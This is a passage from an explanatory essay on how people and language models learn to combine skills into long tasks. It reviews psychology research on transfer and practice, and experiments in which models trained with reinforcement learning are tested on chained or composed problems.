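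These groups were small, and the result without a hint varied considerably. When students memorised only the general's story, 41% solved the puzzle unprompted. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in the early experiments about 10% of students solved it with no story, 30% with a story and 80% in total after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made a significant difference.

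Students did not reliably transfer solutions of their own either. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its answer, and 22 of them thought of dividing the army among the roads. Only nine of those 22 went on to solve the tumour problem with converging rays, although the instructions suggested using the first problem as a guide. Other students had proposed sending small groups down the same road one after another, and many of them applied that idea to the tumour. They suggested spreading the rays out over time, which would not work because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour.

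How people learn an example affects whether they think of it later. Pedone et al. showed students diagrams of arrows meeting at a point. Students who saw still diagrams solved the puzzle unprompted no more often than students who saw no diagram, but 55% of those who watched the arrows move solved it unprompted. Moving arrows that pointed outwards did not help in the same way, so the effect came from seeing forces converge and not just from watching an animation. A second example also helps. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that in Gick and Holyoak's *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), students who read two stories with the same solution did better than students who read one, with or without a hint. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to encourage this kind of transfer, because it makes the examples'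 shared structure easier to see.

A count of shared rules can't explain the effect of a hint, because students who get the hint know the same rules as students who don't. The free-composition view from the first section has the same weakness. An experimenter could check whether this weakness matters for a language model by telling the model which of its skills a long task requires and measuring how much its success rate rises. A large rise would mean the model had the skills but did not recognise when to use them. An engineer who spends a month improving a software library usually has nobody to give such hints.

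### Nine ways for tasks to differ

Researchers have argued about far transfer for a century, partly because they mean different things by "far". In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci list nine dimensions on which the learning and the later task can differ. Three concern content: whether the skill is a fixed procedure or a broad principle, how the learner's performance should change (greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach), and how much the learner has to remember and recognise without help. The six context dimensions are the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task, such as written or spoken.

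On this scheme, the general's story and the tumour puzzle are far apart in field of knowledge and in purpose, since the story was part of a memory test. They are close in time, only minutes apart, and both came on paper. A hint changes only what the student has to recognise unaided. Moving from a ten-line function to a month's work on a software library is also near in some ways and far in others, because the field of knowledge is the same but the engineer must recognise much more without help.

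Barnett and Ceci concluded that a single average for far transfer would be misleading. Psychologists have calculated such averages anyway, and the averages are useful when limited to a narrow question, such as whether a particular kind of training raises scores on general tests.

### Chess lessons, music lessons and memory games

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a demanding memory game improved people's scores on a test of abstract reasoning. The game trains working memory, and many researchers hoped that improving it would help with almost everything. Taatgen notes that several attempts to repeat the result failed, and that a large study by Adrian Owen and colleagues in 2010 also found no such transfer.

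In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) and related papers, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of children who had learned chess or music or done working-memory training. They reported the results as effect sizes, which are differences between groups measured in standard deviations. A child who moves up 0.2 standard deviations from the middle of a typical class would pass about 8% of the other children. On school work and general cognitive tests, chess lessons appeared to produce a gain of about 0.34, music lessons 0.16 and working-memory training 0.12. Working-memory training had a much larger effect, 0.46, on memory tasks similar to the trained ones.

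Even the modest far-transfer figures are probably too high. Many studies compared the trained children with a passive control group, which carries on as usual. Children in a special programme may try harder on the final test because they or their teachers expect them to improve. An active control group, which spends the same time on another interesting activity, removes most of this difference. Sala and Gobet found smaller effects in better-designed studies, including those with active control groups. Very few of the chess studies had an active control group.

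In 2019 Sala and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The meta-analyses covered children, adults and older people, and included training in video games as well as chess, music and working memory. Working-memory training still improved performance on similar memory tasks, but the average far-transfer effect was zero after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. It was also zero for each kind of training and each age group, so the overall average does not seem to be the result of large gains and losses cancelling out.

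A 2020 analysis by Sala and Gobet covered 54 studies of music training and nearly 7,000 children. It found an effect of about 0.2 only in studies with passive control groups and no random assignment, and roughly zero in better-designed studies. Gobet's own template theory predicts this result, but a bias toward his theory would not easily explain why the effect varied with the type of control group. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data in 2022 and argued that a small benefit remains.

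A 2022 study by Anja Pahor, Aaron Seitz and Jaeggi leaves more room for transfer. It covered 460 young adults who had trained on memory games or other activities. Gains in reasoning appeared mainly among people who had also improved on an unfamiliar version of the memory game. This may mean that far transfer depends on near transfer, which would fit Taatgen's model. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to improve, so those who improved on both tests may simply have been more motivated.

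Nicholas Judd and Torkel Klingberg's 2021 study is stronger on that point, because they randomly assigned 17,648 children aged six to eight to different kinds of spatial training. All the children practised mathematics on a computer for seven weeks. Those who also trained their spatial working memory or reasoning learned more mathematics than those who practised rotating shapes in their heads. Since every child trained on something, expectations can't easily explain the difference. The children were also learning mathematics, though, so the result does not mean that a memory game alone would have taught them any.

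### Learning the next thing faster

Most of these studies train people and then test them on something new, with no help and no time to learn it. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that such tests miss much of what education is for. They proposed measuring preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier experience helps people learn when they have books, teachers or a chance to try things out. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers find transfer very rare and others find it everywhere. They may disagree partly because some measure how well people do a new task without help and others measure how well people learn it.

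In one example, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans, so on a conventional test the extra years of school seemed to have done little. But the college students' education had helped them ask better questions, which showed when both groups listed what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked mostly about the birds themselves, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and which specialists a rescue would need.

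In an experiment Schwartz and Bransford published in 1998, some students analysed data from memory experiments and others summarised a chapter on the same research. Both groups then heard a lecture, and those who had analysed the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which analysed the data twice but heard no lecture, did poorly. The analysis had prepared students to learn from the lecture, but this benefit did not show up without the lecture.

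In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practice on one task might not improve performance on another and yet might help people improve at it faster. Their experiments did not test this, although Singley and Anderson's came closer by measuring how quickly people learned a new text editor. Similarly, an AI model that fails a new long task while its internal numbers are fixed might still need far fewer examples to learn it than a model without the earlier training. A single score on the task would not show this difference.

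Schooling is the largest case of varied practice over many years. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Better students tend to stay in school longer, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability. Some adjusted for earlier intelligence scores, some used changes in the school-leaving age, and others compared children whose birthdays fell just either side of the cut-off date for starting school. Each extra year of education raised intelligence scores by one to five points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

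This is far more than memory games achieve, although a year of school also takes much more time. It may still be consistent with identical elements, because intelligence tests contain words, arithmetic and timed puzzles, and schools teach or practise all of these. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied this question using about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and further tests at about 70. Their results fitted best with education improving particular skills directly, rather than improving a general ability that then raised every score.

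Training a model on millions of varied tasks is more like schooling than like practicing a memory game. If Ritchie and colleagues are right about the Scots they studied, such training could make a model good at many tasks without giving it a general ability to complete tasks whose demands its training didn't cover.

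## How people learn whole tasks and learn without clear feedback

Pianists usually practise a difficult piece one awkward passage at a time, with the left hand alone, or at half speed, rather than repeatedly playing it straight through. Psychologists call this part-task practice. They have compared it with whole-task practice since 1900, when Lottie Steffens found that people learned a stanza of poetry better by studying it whole than in pieces. Teague, Gittelman and Park (1994) note in *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training* that many early studies had only one subject, often the experimenter. Interest grew during and after the Second World War, because armed forces had to train people for jobs that were too complicated or too dangerous to practise whole.

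### When the parts add up

The pianists use the three standard ways of splitting a task. Working on one passage is segmentation, which divides a task by time. Playing one hand's part is fractionation, which separates things that people must eventually do together. Playing slowly is simplification, which keeps the task whole but makes it easier.

Segmentation has the best record. In an experiment described in *Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique* (Goettl and Shute, 1996), Dennis Wightman and Frank Sistrunk taught students to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier. The students first practised the last 2,000 feet before touchdown, then started from 4,000 feet, and then from 6,000. They landed better than students who had done the same amount of practice on the whole approach. One likely reason is that a beginner who drifts off course early in a full approach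 never gets to practise a good landing from a good position. Simplification did less well. People who learned to follow a moving target with easy controls then did better with harder controls than complete beginners, but worse than people who had used the harder controls all along.

In 1963, James Naylor and George Briggs proposed that the best way to practise a task depends on its complexity, meaning how demanding each part is, and its organisation, meaning how much the parts depend on one another. Flying a helicopter is highly organised because moving one control forces the pilot to adjust the others. Learning capital cities and the dates of kings for a quiz is hardly organised at all. Their general rule was that people should practise highly organised tasks whole, and that practising the parts separately becomes the better choice as loosely organised tasks get more complex.

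By this rule, an engineer improving a software library should learn on whole libraries, since a choice about speed in one place limits choices elsewhere. But tests of the rule have had mixed results. Teague and colleagues report that Robert Stammers, in a 1980 critique, found few tests, some of which contradicted the rule, and no agreed way to measure complexity or organisation. Thorndike's identical elements had the same measurement problem. Several later experiments also went against the rule, favouring part practice for tasks that were both difficult and organised.

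In 1985 Wightman and Gavan Lintern reviewed the research on movement skills and found that the results of training depended heavily on how the task was split. Segmentation often worked better than practicing the whole task, but fractionation did so only when trainers had a systematic way to choose the parts.

In 2013 Christopher Wickens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about adults learning mostly mental skills. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014) reports the figures, which come from 65 comparisons in 22 studies. Overall, people who had practised the parts scored 13% lower on the whole task than people who had practised the whole. The two groups did equally well when the parts were done one after another, but when the parts had to be done at the same time, people who had practised them separately scored 29% lower.

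The overall figure is shaky because the researchers counted several results from one study as if they were independent, and a more conventional measure, available for 35 of the comparisons, showed almost no disadvantage to practicing parts separately. The disadvantage of separating parts that are performed at the same time is more convincing because it was clear on both measures. For example, someone who has learned to drive and to read a map separately has had no practice in deciding when to look away from the road.

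### Learning to coordinate

In the 1980s the US Defense Department's research agency paid several groups of psychologists to compare training methods using the same computer game, Space Fortress. The player steers a ship that keeps drifting, and shoots at a fortress in the middle of the screen. The player must also work out whether each mine that appears is friendly, while watching for symbols that offer a bonus.

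John Frederiksen and Barbara White identified the skills and strategies good players used, then built small games that each trained one or a few of them. People who began with the small games ended with higher scores on the full game than people who had played it throughout. This is the strongest case for practicing parts separately when a task requires doing them at the same time, and it depended on a careful analysis of expert play before training began.

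Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues (1989), in *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, then compared three kinds of training in 33 people. One group spent part of its time on small games like Frederiksen and White's. A second always played the full game, but trainers told its members to concentrate on different parts at different times and gave them feedback on those parts. A third simply played the full game. The first group scored highest and the third lowest. But when the players had to do another task at the same time, the second group's scores fell the least, apparently because its training had taught its members to manage competing demands.

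Wickens and colleagues also found a gain of about 27% from this method, which trainers call variable-priority training. Daniel Gopher, who helped develop it, reported in 1994 that Israeli air force cadets who had spent ten hours training on Space Fortress later flew better than similar cadets who had not. The game looks little like a cockpit, so control of attention may be part of what carried over.

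Part practice can also fail because trainers choose the wrong parts. Goettl and Shute used a desktop flight simulator to test a way of finding the right ones. They trained some people only on the full flying task and then tested them on its possible components. If people improved on a component without practising it separately, flying had probably exercised it. Only some components passed this test. In a second experiment, practising only those components prepared people as well as practising the full task did.

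Skill at a whole task sometimes depends very little on skill at its parts. Goettl and Shute describe a 1983 study by Timothy Salthouse and Kenneth Prill, in which people judged where the paths of moving objects would cross. Better and worse performers were about equally good at the component tasks, but the better ones repeated the sequence of steps to refine their answer, while the worse ones went through it once.

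Part practice also tends to remove the need to choose which procedure to use. The National Academies review cites Davida Charney and Lynne Reder's argument that if an exercise makes that choice obvious, the learner gets no practice in recognising when to use the procedure. A student who does a page of problems headed "quadratic equations" may fail to recognise a quadratic equation in a physics exam.

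John Anderson has defended a larger role for the parts of a task. His paper *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* examines the claim that learning over tens of hours is built from learning on a scale of fractions of a second. A simulated air-traffic control task provides good support for this, because improvement on the whole task broke down into improvement on its components. But people also learned to spend less time looking at irrelevant areas of the screen, and they could hardly have learned that from exercises with nothing irrelevant on the screen.

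These experiments support free composition when people do the steps in order and someone has identified the right steps. When the parts compete for attention or affect one another, people need some practice on the whole task. But most of the tasks took minutes, and no experiment has randomly assigned engineers to spend five years either doing small exercises or writing whole libraries.

### Ordering beer

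In all of these experiments, the learners found out quickly how well they had done. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of MIT studied what happens when they don't. He used a board game in which four players run a supply chain for beer. A retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week the players decide how many cases to order. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive.

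Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees this, and the players may not talk to one another. Stocks fall, players order more, and nothing comes for a month, so they order more again. When all the beer eventually arrives, they stop ordering. In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, the average team's costs were $2,028. The best version of a simple ordering rule would have cost $204.

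Sterman found that a simple formula described most players' decisions well. Leaving out the beer needed for normal weekly sales, it comes to:

*extra order* = *α* × (*shortage* − *β* × *extra beer already on the way*)

Here *α* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and *β* is the share of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. A careful player has a *β* of 1, but players averaged about a third.

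Suppose a player is 12 cases short and tries to close the whole gap every week, so *α* is 1. In the first week the player orders 12 extra cases, which would be enough. In the second week none of them has arrived, and the player counts only four of the 12 on order, so the gap seems to be eight and the player orders eight more. By the end of the fourth week the player has ordered nearly 29 extra cases to fill a gap of 12.

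The players also blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew large waves, although customer orders had actually risen once and then stayed level. A manager who makes this mistake after one bad year will try to forecast customer demand better the next year, and will keep ignoring the beer already ordered but not yet delivered.

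Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether players struggled only because they didn't know what customers would want. They told everyone in advance how demand would vary, and the swings still appeared. In a second experiment, they let players see one another's stocks, which reduced the swings only somewhat. In most experiments of this type, people do worse than a simple rule would, especially when the effects of their decisions are delayed or indirect.

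### Kind and wicked environments

Whole professions differ in similar ways. In 1992 James Shanteau compared studies of expert judgment and sorted occupations by how well their members had performed. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots did well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others.

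In Shanteau's comparison of separate studies of experts, the successful ones tended to judge physical things that stay much the same, whereas the others mostly had to predict what people would do. The successful experts also faced similar cases repeatedly, received feedback and could break a problem into parts. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and American forecasters' percentages have been close to how often it actually rained. But the studies used different standards and the helpful conditions usually occurred together, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to feedback.

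The psychologist Robin Hogarth gave this distinction its best-known names, kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, the feedback people receive matches the situations in which they will later use what they have learned, while in a wicked one it is missing, late or misleading. One of Hogarth's examples is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt each patient's tongue with unwashed fingers and so was probably infecting them, but every new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

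In this case the feedback was clear and fairly prompt, but it led to the wrong conclusion. A waiter can make the same mistake by deciding that well-dressed customers tip more and giving them better service. More experience makes both people more confident without making them more accurate. To test their beliefs, they would have to do something that seemed pointless to them, such as washing their hands or giving poorly dressed customers the best service.

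Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein admired experienced firefighters who ordered a crew out of a building just before the floor collapsed but couldn't say how they knew. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, beginning in the Israeli army, where his own confident assessments of future officers turned out to be almost useless. After several years of discussion, they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009).

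Kahneman and Klein agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that the available signs predict what will happen, and if the person has had a long time to learn those signs with prompt, clear feedback. The results needn't be certain. A good poker player loses many well-played hands, but the odds are stable and there are thousands of hands to learn from. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

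A person can meet the conditions for learning one part of a job but not another. A therapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later. An engineer who has maintained software for a decade may be right to feel uneasy about a change that will break something the same afternoon, but has had much less feedback to train a feeling that users will want a feature next year.

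### The dispute over deliberate practice

If feedback matters this much, practice should explain more of the differences in skill among chess players than among managers. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies that measured both practice and performance. They calculated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people's results are spread, was associated with differences in practice. The approximate figures below include corrections they made in 2018.

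| Field | Variance in performance that practice explains |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sport | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |

Even 24% is a smaller effect than it sounds, because the typical gap between a player's result and the average would shrink by only about 13% if every player in those studies had practised the same amount. Practice explained more of the differences in performance for predictable activities, such as running, than for unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

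Anders Ericsson, who introduced the idea of deliberate practice, objected that the analysis had counted many activities that did not qualify. His definition required a teacher to set exercises for a particular student, with immediate feedback and repeated attempts. In 2019 Ericsson and Kyle Harwell kept only the studies that they thought met this standard. In these studies, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they allowed for errors in measuring practice and performance. Macnamara and Hambrick replied that Ericsson's earlier work had itself counted practice that students designed for themselves, and that the definition had shifted. The 61% depends heavily on how large the measurement errors were, so 29% is the safer figure, and it is fairly close to the original results for games and music.

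The dispute affects the professions most. The 1% figure for them comes from only a few studies, and few of the people studied had anything like a coach who set exercises and marked them within the hour. On Ericsson's reading, the figure shows mainly that professionals rarely practise in this way. The figure also doesn't measure how much people improve over a career. If every surgeon had done exactly 1,000 operations, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if it had made all of them much safer.

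### Which long tasks people learn

Surgery is one of the better cases for learning, even though its results come slowly. In 2007 Andrew Vickers and colleagues studied more than 7,000 men whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. If the surgeon had done about ten such operations before, the cancer had an estimated 17.9% chance of returning within five years. If the surgeon had done about 250, the chance was 10.7%. Surgeons could learn from each patient much sooner than five years, because a laboratory examines the removed tissue within days and reports whether any cancer reached its edge. People also seem to learn other long jobs, such as building a house, reasonably well when each stage shows whether the previous one was sound.

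Starting a company is harder to learn. Paul Gompers and colleagues found that among founders with venture capital, those who had taken an earlier company public had a 30% chance of succeeding with the next one, compared with 20% for those who had failed before and 18% for first-time founders. Years of running a company that failed therefore seem to have added about two percentage points. The successful founders may have learned more, but they may also have been more able or better connected from the beginning.

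Large organisations can also repeat a task for decades without improving. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28%, and overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg suspects that planners often understate costs on purpose to get projects approved, in which case they have learned what gets rewarded. Political experts also forecast poorly. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts over two decades and found that on average they barely beat random guessing.

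Most people have help with long, ambiguous tasks. A senior engineer who reads a junior's design can predict within a day that users will hate it, while learning this from users would take a year. The engineer also explains why, which the outcome alone wouldn't show. A doctoral supervisor does much the same over several years, while giving the student gradually larger pieces of the work.

Apprenticeship has limits, according to the National Academies review. An apprentice can slow the work down, some jobs have no safe place for a beginner, and theories of apprenticeship don't explain well how a helper becomes a master. So institutions build substitutes. The US Army sends units to the Mojave Desert for four weeks of simulated battles, where they can lose without anyone dying. Many organisations hold debriefs, in which a team goes over what it did and why. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance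 Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% over control groups.

Formal training at work also helps. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) found an average gain of about 0.6 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained worker ahead of roughly 73% of untrained ones. Gains in results that mattered to the organisation were about as large as gains in what people learned in the course, although only 26 of the samples measured organisational results.

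But a mentor's quick verdict is only as good as the mentor's own experience. For some two thousand years, doctors taught their apprentices to treat fevers by draining blood. Many patients recovered, as they would have without treatment, so both teacher and student believed that bleeding worked. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a doctor in Paris, compared pneumonia patients bled early in the illness with others bled later. He found that bleeding did far less good than his colleagues believed, but many of them went on using it for decades.

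## Experiments that train language models on parts and test them on longer wholes

Until about 2024, researchers had good reason to doubt that neural networks could combine skills. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn short commands into sequences of actions, and found that a network could learn a command on its own but fail to use it inside a longer one. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can become less accurate as a calculation gets more complex. Dingli Yu and colleagues then built SKILL-MIX, a test in which a model writes a few sentences that use several language skills at once, such as a metaphor and a red herring. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, could combine five or six skills, but Llama-2-70B struggled with three. In 2024 Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, in *Can Models Learn Skill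 Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned a smaller Llama model, continuing its text-prediction training on selected examples. After training on texts that each used one skill, it met 5% of three-skill requests, up from 4%. Training instead on texts with up to three skills raised the figure to 37%, although none of those texts had combined the skills used in the test.

### Is practice on the parts enough?

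In that experiment, training on single skills barely improved performance on combinations, while training on some combinations improved performance on others. But GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the answers, and writing skills have no exact boundaries. Most later experiments use RL on small artificial tasks, whose parts researchers can list and whose answers a program can check.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used 25 small functions that alter a string of characters, with meaningless names so that a model can't guess what they do. The function func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another, func_15, puts « and » around each character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 turns "aab" into «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 is applied.

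Yuan and colleagues first taught all 25 functions, one at a time, to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained it with RL on problems that used some of the functions and tested it on problems that used the others. After RL on single functions, it solved about 90% of single-function problems. If its errors were independent, as the free-composition answer assumes, it should have solved about 81% of problems with two nested functions and 73% with three. It solved fewer than 25% with two and almost none with three.

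By contrast, after RL on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs, about 30% of problems with three nested functions and 15% of those with four, although it had never trained on more than two. Before this training, it mostly ignored the nesting, for example by applying one function and stopping, or misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was within a single function.

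At depth five, the model that had practised pairs with RL led the model without that RL by about 4 percentage points when each had one try per problem, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024 tries. Some researchers argue that RL only makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. If so, the model without the RL should have caught up with more tries.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on correct solutions to the same pairs. It solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of problems at depth three. Fine-tuning worked for Zhao and colleagues, so its failure here may depend on the task. Fine-tuning may have done worse than RL because it shows a model only good solutions, while RL also makes the model's usual mistakes less likely.

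*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the September 2026 study described in the first section, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on problems involving five ways of storing data, such as lists and search trees. The model practised either single operations, such as one insertion, or whole sequences of them. The practice problems had sizes from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

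Training on single insertions only slightly improved the model's performance on long runs of insertions. When the long task mixed insertions with deletions, training on single operations helped little or not at all. The hardest task was to split data into branches, work on each branch and merge the results. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the single steps of this task, but the version trained only on those steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the task grew. Training on whole sequences helped with all three kinds of task and kept the model good at single operations, but the model's score on the branching task still fell sharply as the problems got larger.

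The same study explains mathematically how a model can be nearly perfect at the parts and still fail at the whole. If the model's error rate on single-step exercises is *e*, its chance of failing a long task is at most *C* × *e*, where *C* measures how badly the exercises represent the situations that arise inside long tasks. For each situation, the study divides the number of times it occurs in an average long task by its share of the exercises, and *C* is the largest of these ratios.

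If the exercises match the long tasks perfectly, *C* is the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate fails a ten-step task at most 10% of the time. But suppose every long task includes deleting the last item in a list, and only one exercise in 1,000 does. *C* is then at least 1,000, and a model that always gets this deletion wrong could score 99.9% on the exercises and fail every long task. The free-composition arithmetic in the first section assumed that the steps in a long task are no harder than those in the exercises.

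Training on single problems helps more when each problem has several steps. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) linked mathematics problems so that each needs the answer to the one before. They used RL to train Qwen models of four sizes on either ordinary problems or linked pairs, then tested them on chains of three, which none of the models had practised.

| Parameters | Chains of three solved after RL on ordinary problems | After RL that included linked pairs |
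|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The 30-billion model probably did worse than the 14-billion one because it uses only part of its network for each token. Training on linked pairs helped every model, but even without it the models solved 40% to 70% of the chains. Ordinary mathematics problems require using one result to get the next, so practice on them is partly practice at combining. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger than any of these and have trained on far more such problems, so they probably gain less from extra practice at linking.

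### How a reward at the end teaches the middle

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school word problems into chains and rewards a model only for the final answer. It shows how a model can learn to solve the intermediate steps without anyone marking them.

Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes, so she earned $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that, $100, and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much, so she still needs $5. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week, and each letter is five pages long, one page for each dollar Betty still needs. He writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages a year, and the program that scores the model checks only this final answer.

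If the model leaves out the grandparents, Betty needs $35 and James writes 7,280 pages. If the model calculates Weng's pay for a full hour, she earns $12, Betty needs $15, and James writes 3,120 pages. The number of pages is always 208 times the dollars Betty needs, so the model can reach 1,040 only if it finds that Betty needs $5 or if a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

The common RL method GRPO uses this dependence. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that in eight attempts, the model forgets the grandparents four times. In the other four it correctly finds that Betty needs $5, and three of these go on to reach 1,040, while the fourth assumes that a year has 50 weeks. The three successful attempts each get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, so the average is 0.375. Each successful attempt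 is 0.625 above the average, so training makes all its steps more likely, in proportion to that difference. Each failed attempt is 0.375 below the average, so training makes its steps less likely.

Counting the grandparents' gift appears in three successful attempts and one failed one, for a total push of 3 × 0.625 − 0.375, or +1.5. Forgetting it appears in four failed attempts, for a total of −1.5. The model therefore becomes more likely to count the gift, although nobody scored that step. (GRPO also rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their direction.)

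Xu and colleagues checked whether models really learn this way. Only 0.43% of the attempts they analysed reached the right final answer after a wrong intermediate one, and the models got steadily better at finding the intermediate answer as training continued. The gain in test scores came from having to work out the first answer and then use it. On average over six standard tests, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% after RL on properly linked pairs of problems and 28.1% after ordinary RL. It scored 28.0% when the training gave it the first answer, and 24.8% when the two problems stood side by side with no link.

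Linking also makes problems useful for training again after they have become too easy. When a model solves a problem on all eight attempts, every attempt gets the average score, so training on that problem changes nothing. In one run of ordinary RL, more than half of the problems had reached this point after about 50 rounds, and the share later settled at around 75%. Joining two easy problems makes a harder one that the model sometimes fails, so it can learn from it.

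The word-problem chain works this well only because a mistake in the middle almost always makes the final answer wrong. If the last question had been whether James writes more than 500 pages a year, the answer would have been yes in all eight attempts, and the model would have earned the same reward whether or not it remembered the grandparents. If many different routes can produce the same final result, rewarding that result teaches a model much less about the route, even when the result is easy to check.

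### Making the chain longer in stages

A curriculum is a training order that moves from short or easy problems to longer or harder ones. Motwani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one word problem at a time, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared it with models trained with the same amount of computing on single problems only, on a random mixture of lengths, or on chains of five from the start. The table gives the percentage of new chains each model solved.

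| Training | 1 problem | 2 linked | 3 linked | 4 linked | 5 linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Before RL the model solved 82.8% of single problems, so with independent errors it should have solved about 69% of linked pairs, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by splitting each step into two separate skills, solving the problem and carrying the earlier results correctly into it. If *p* is the chance of solving a single problem and *σ* the chance of carrying the first answer over correctly, the model solves a pair with probability *p* × *p* × *σ*. The figures in the table imply that *σ* rose from about 51% before training to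 about 79% after the curriculum while *p* hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement on pairs came from carrying the first answer over more reliably.

Training on the random mixture made the model much worse at chains, and training on chains of five alone helped little. The curriculum also helped slightly on chains longer than those in its last stage. The model solved 3.5% of chains of six, 3.2% of chains of seven and 2.2% of chains of eight, up from 0.8% or less before training. A model that solves 86% of single problems would solve 47% of chains of five if its errors were independent, so solving 9.8% of them is still poor.

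Motwani and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for the curriculum. If a model at first gets each step right half the time, it will finish a ten-step chain about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-step chain about once in a million. RL needs some successes to compare with the failures, so the number of attempts needed for a useful adjustment grows exponentially with the chain's length.

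Now suppose the developers lengthen the chain one step at a time and want the model to eventually finish ten-step chains half the time. The model must then get each step right about 93% of the time before they add the next. When they add the tenth, it already gets through the first nine about 54% of the time. Even if it gets the new step right only half the time, about one attempt in four earns a reward. Under these simplified assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the chain's length.

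The argument assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, that carrying results at each new length is a separate skill, and that later steps aren't drastically harder to learn than earlier ones. Any of these assumptions may fail in real training. The preprint of *h1* stated that a curriculum achieves an exponential improvement, but the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) states only that it "could".

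Xu and colleagues also got their best results by lengthening the chains in stages. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4% on the six standard tests after training on ordinary problems and then on pairs, and 36.4% after a further stage with chains of three. Training on chains of three from the start gave 29.8%, slightly below the 30.3% from pairs alone. But the staged models trained for longer, which may explain some of their lead.

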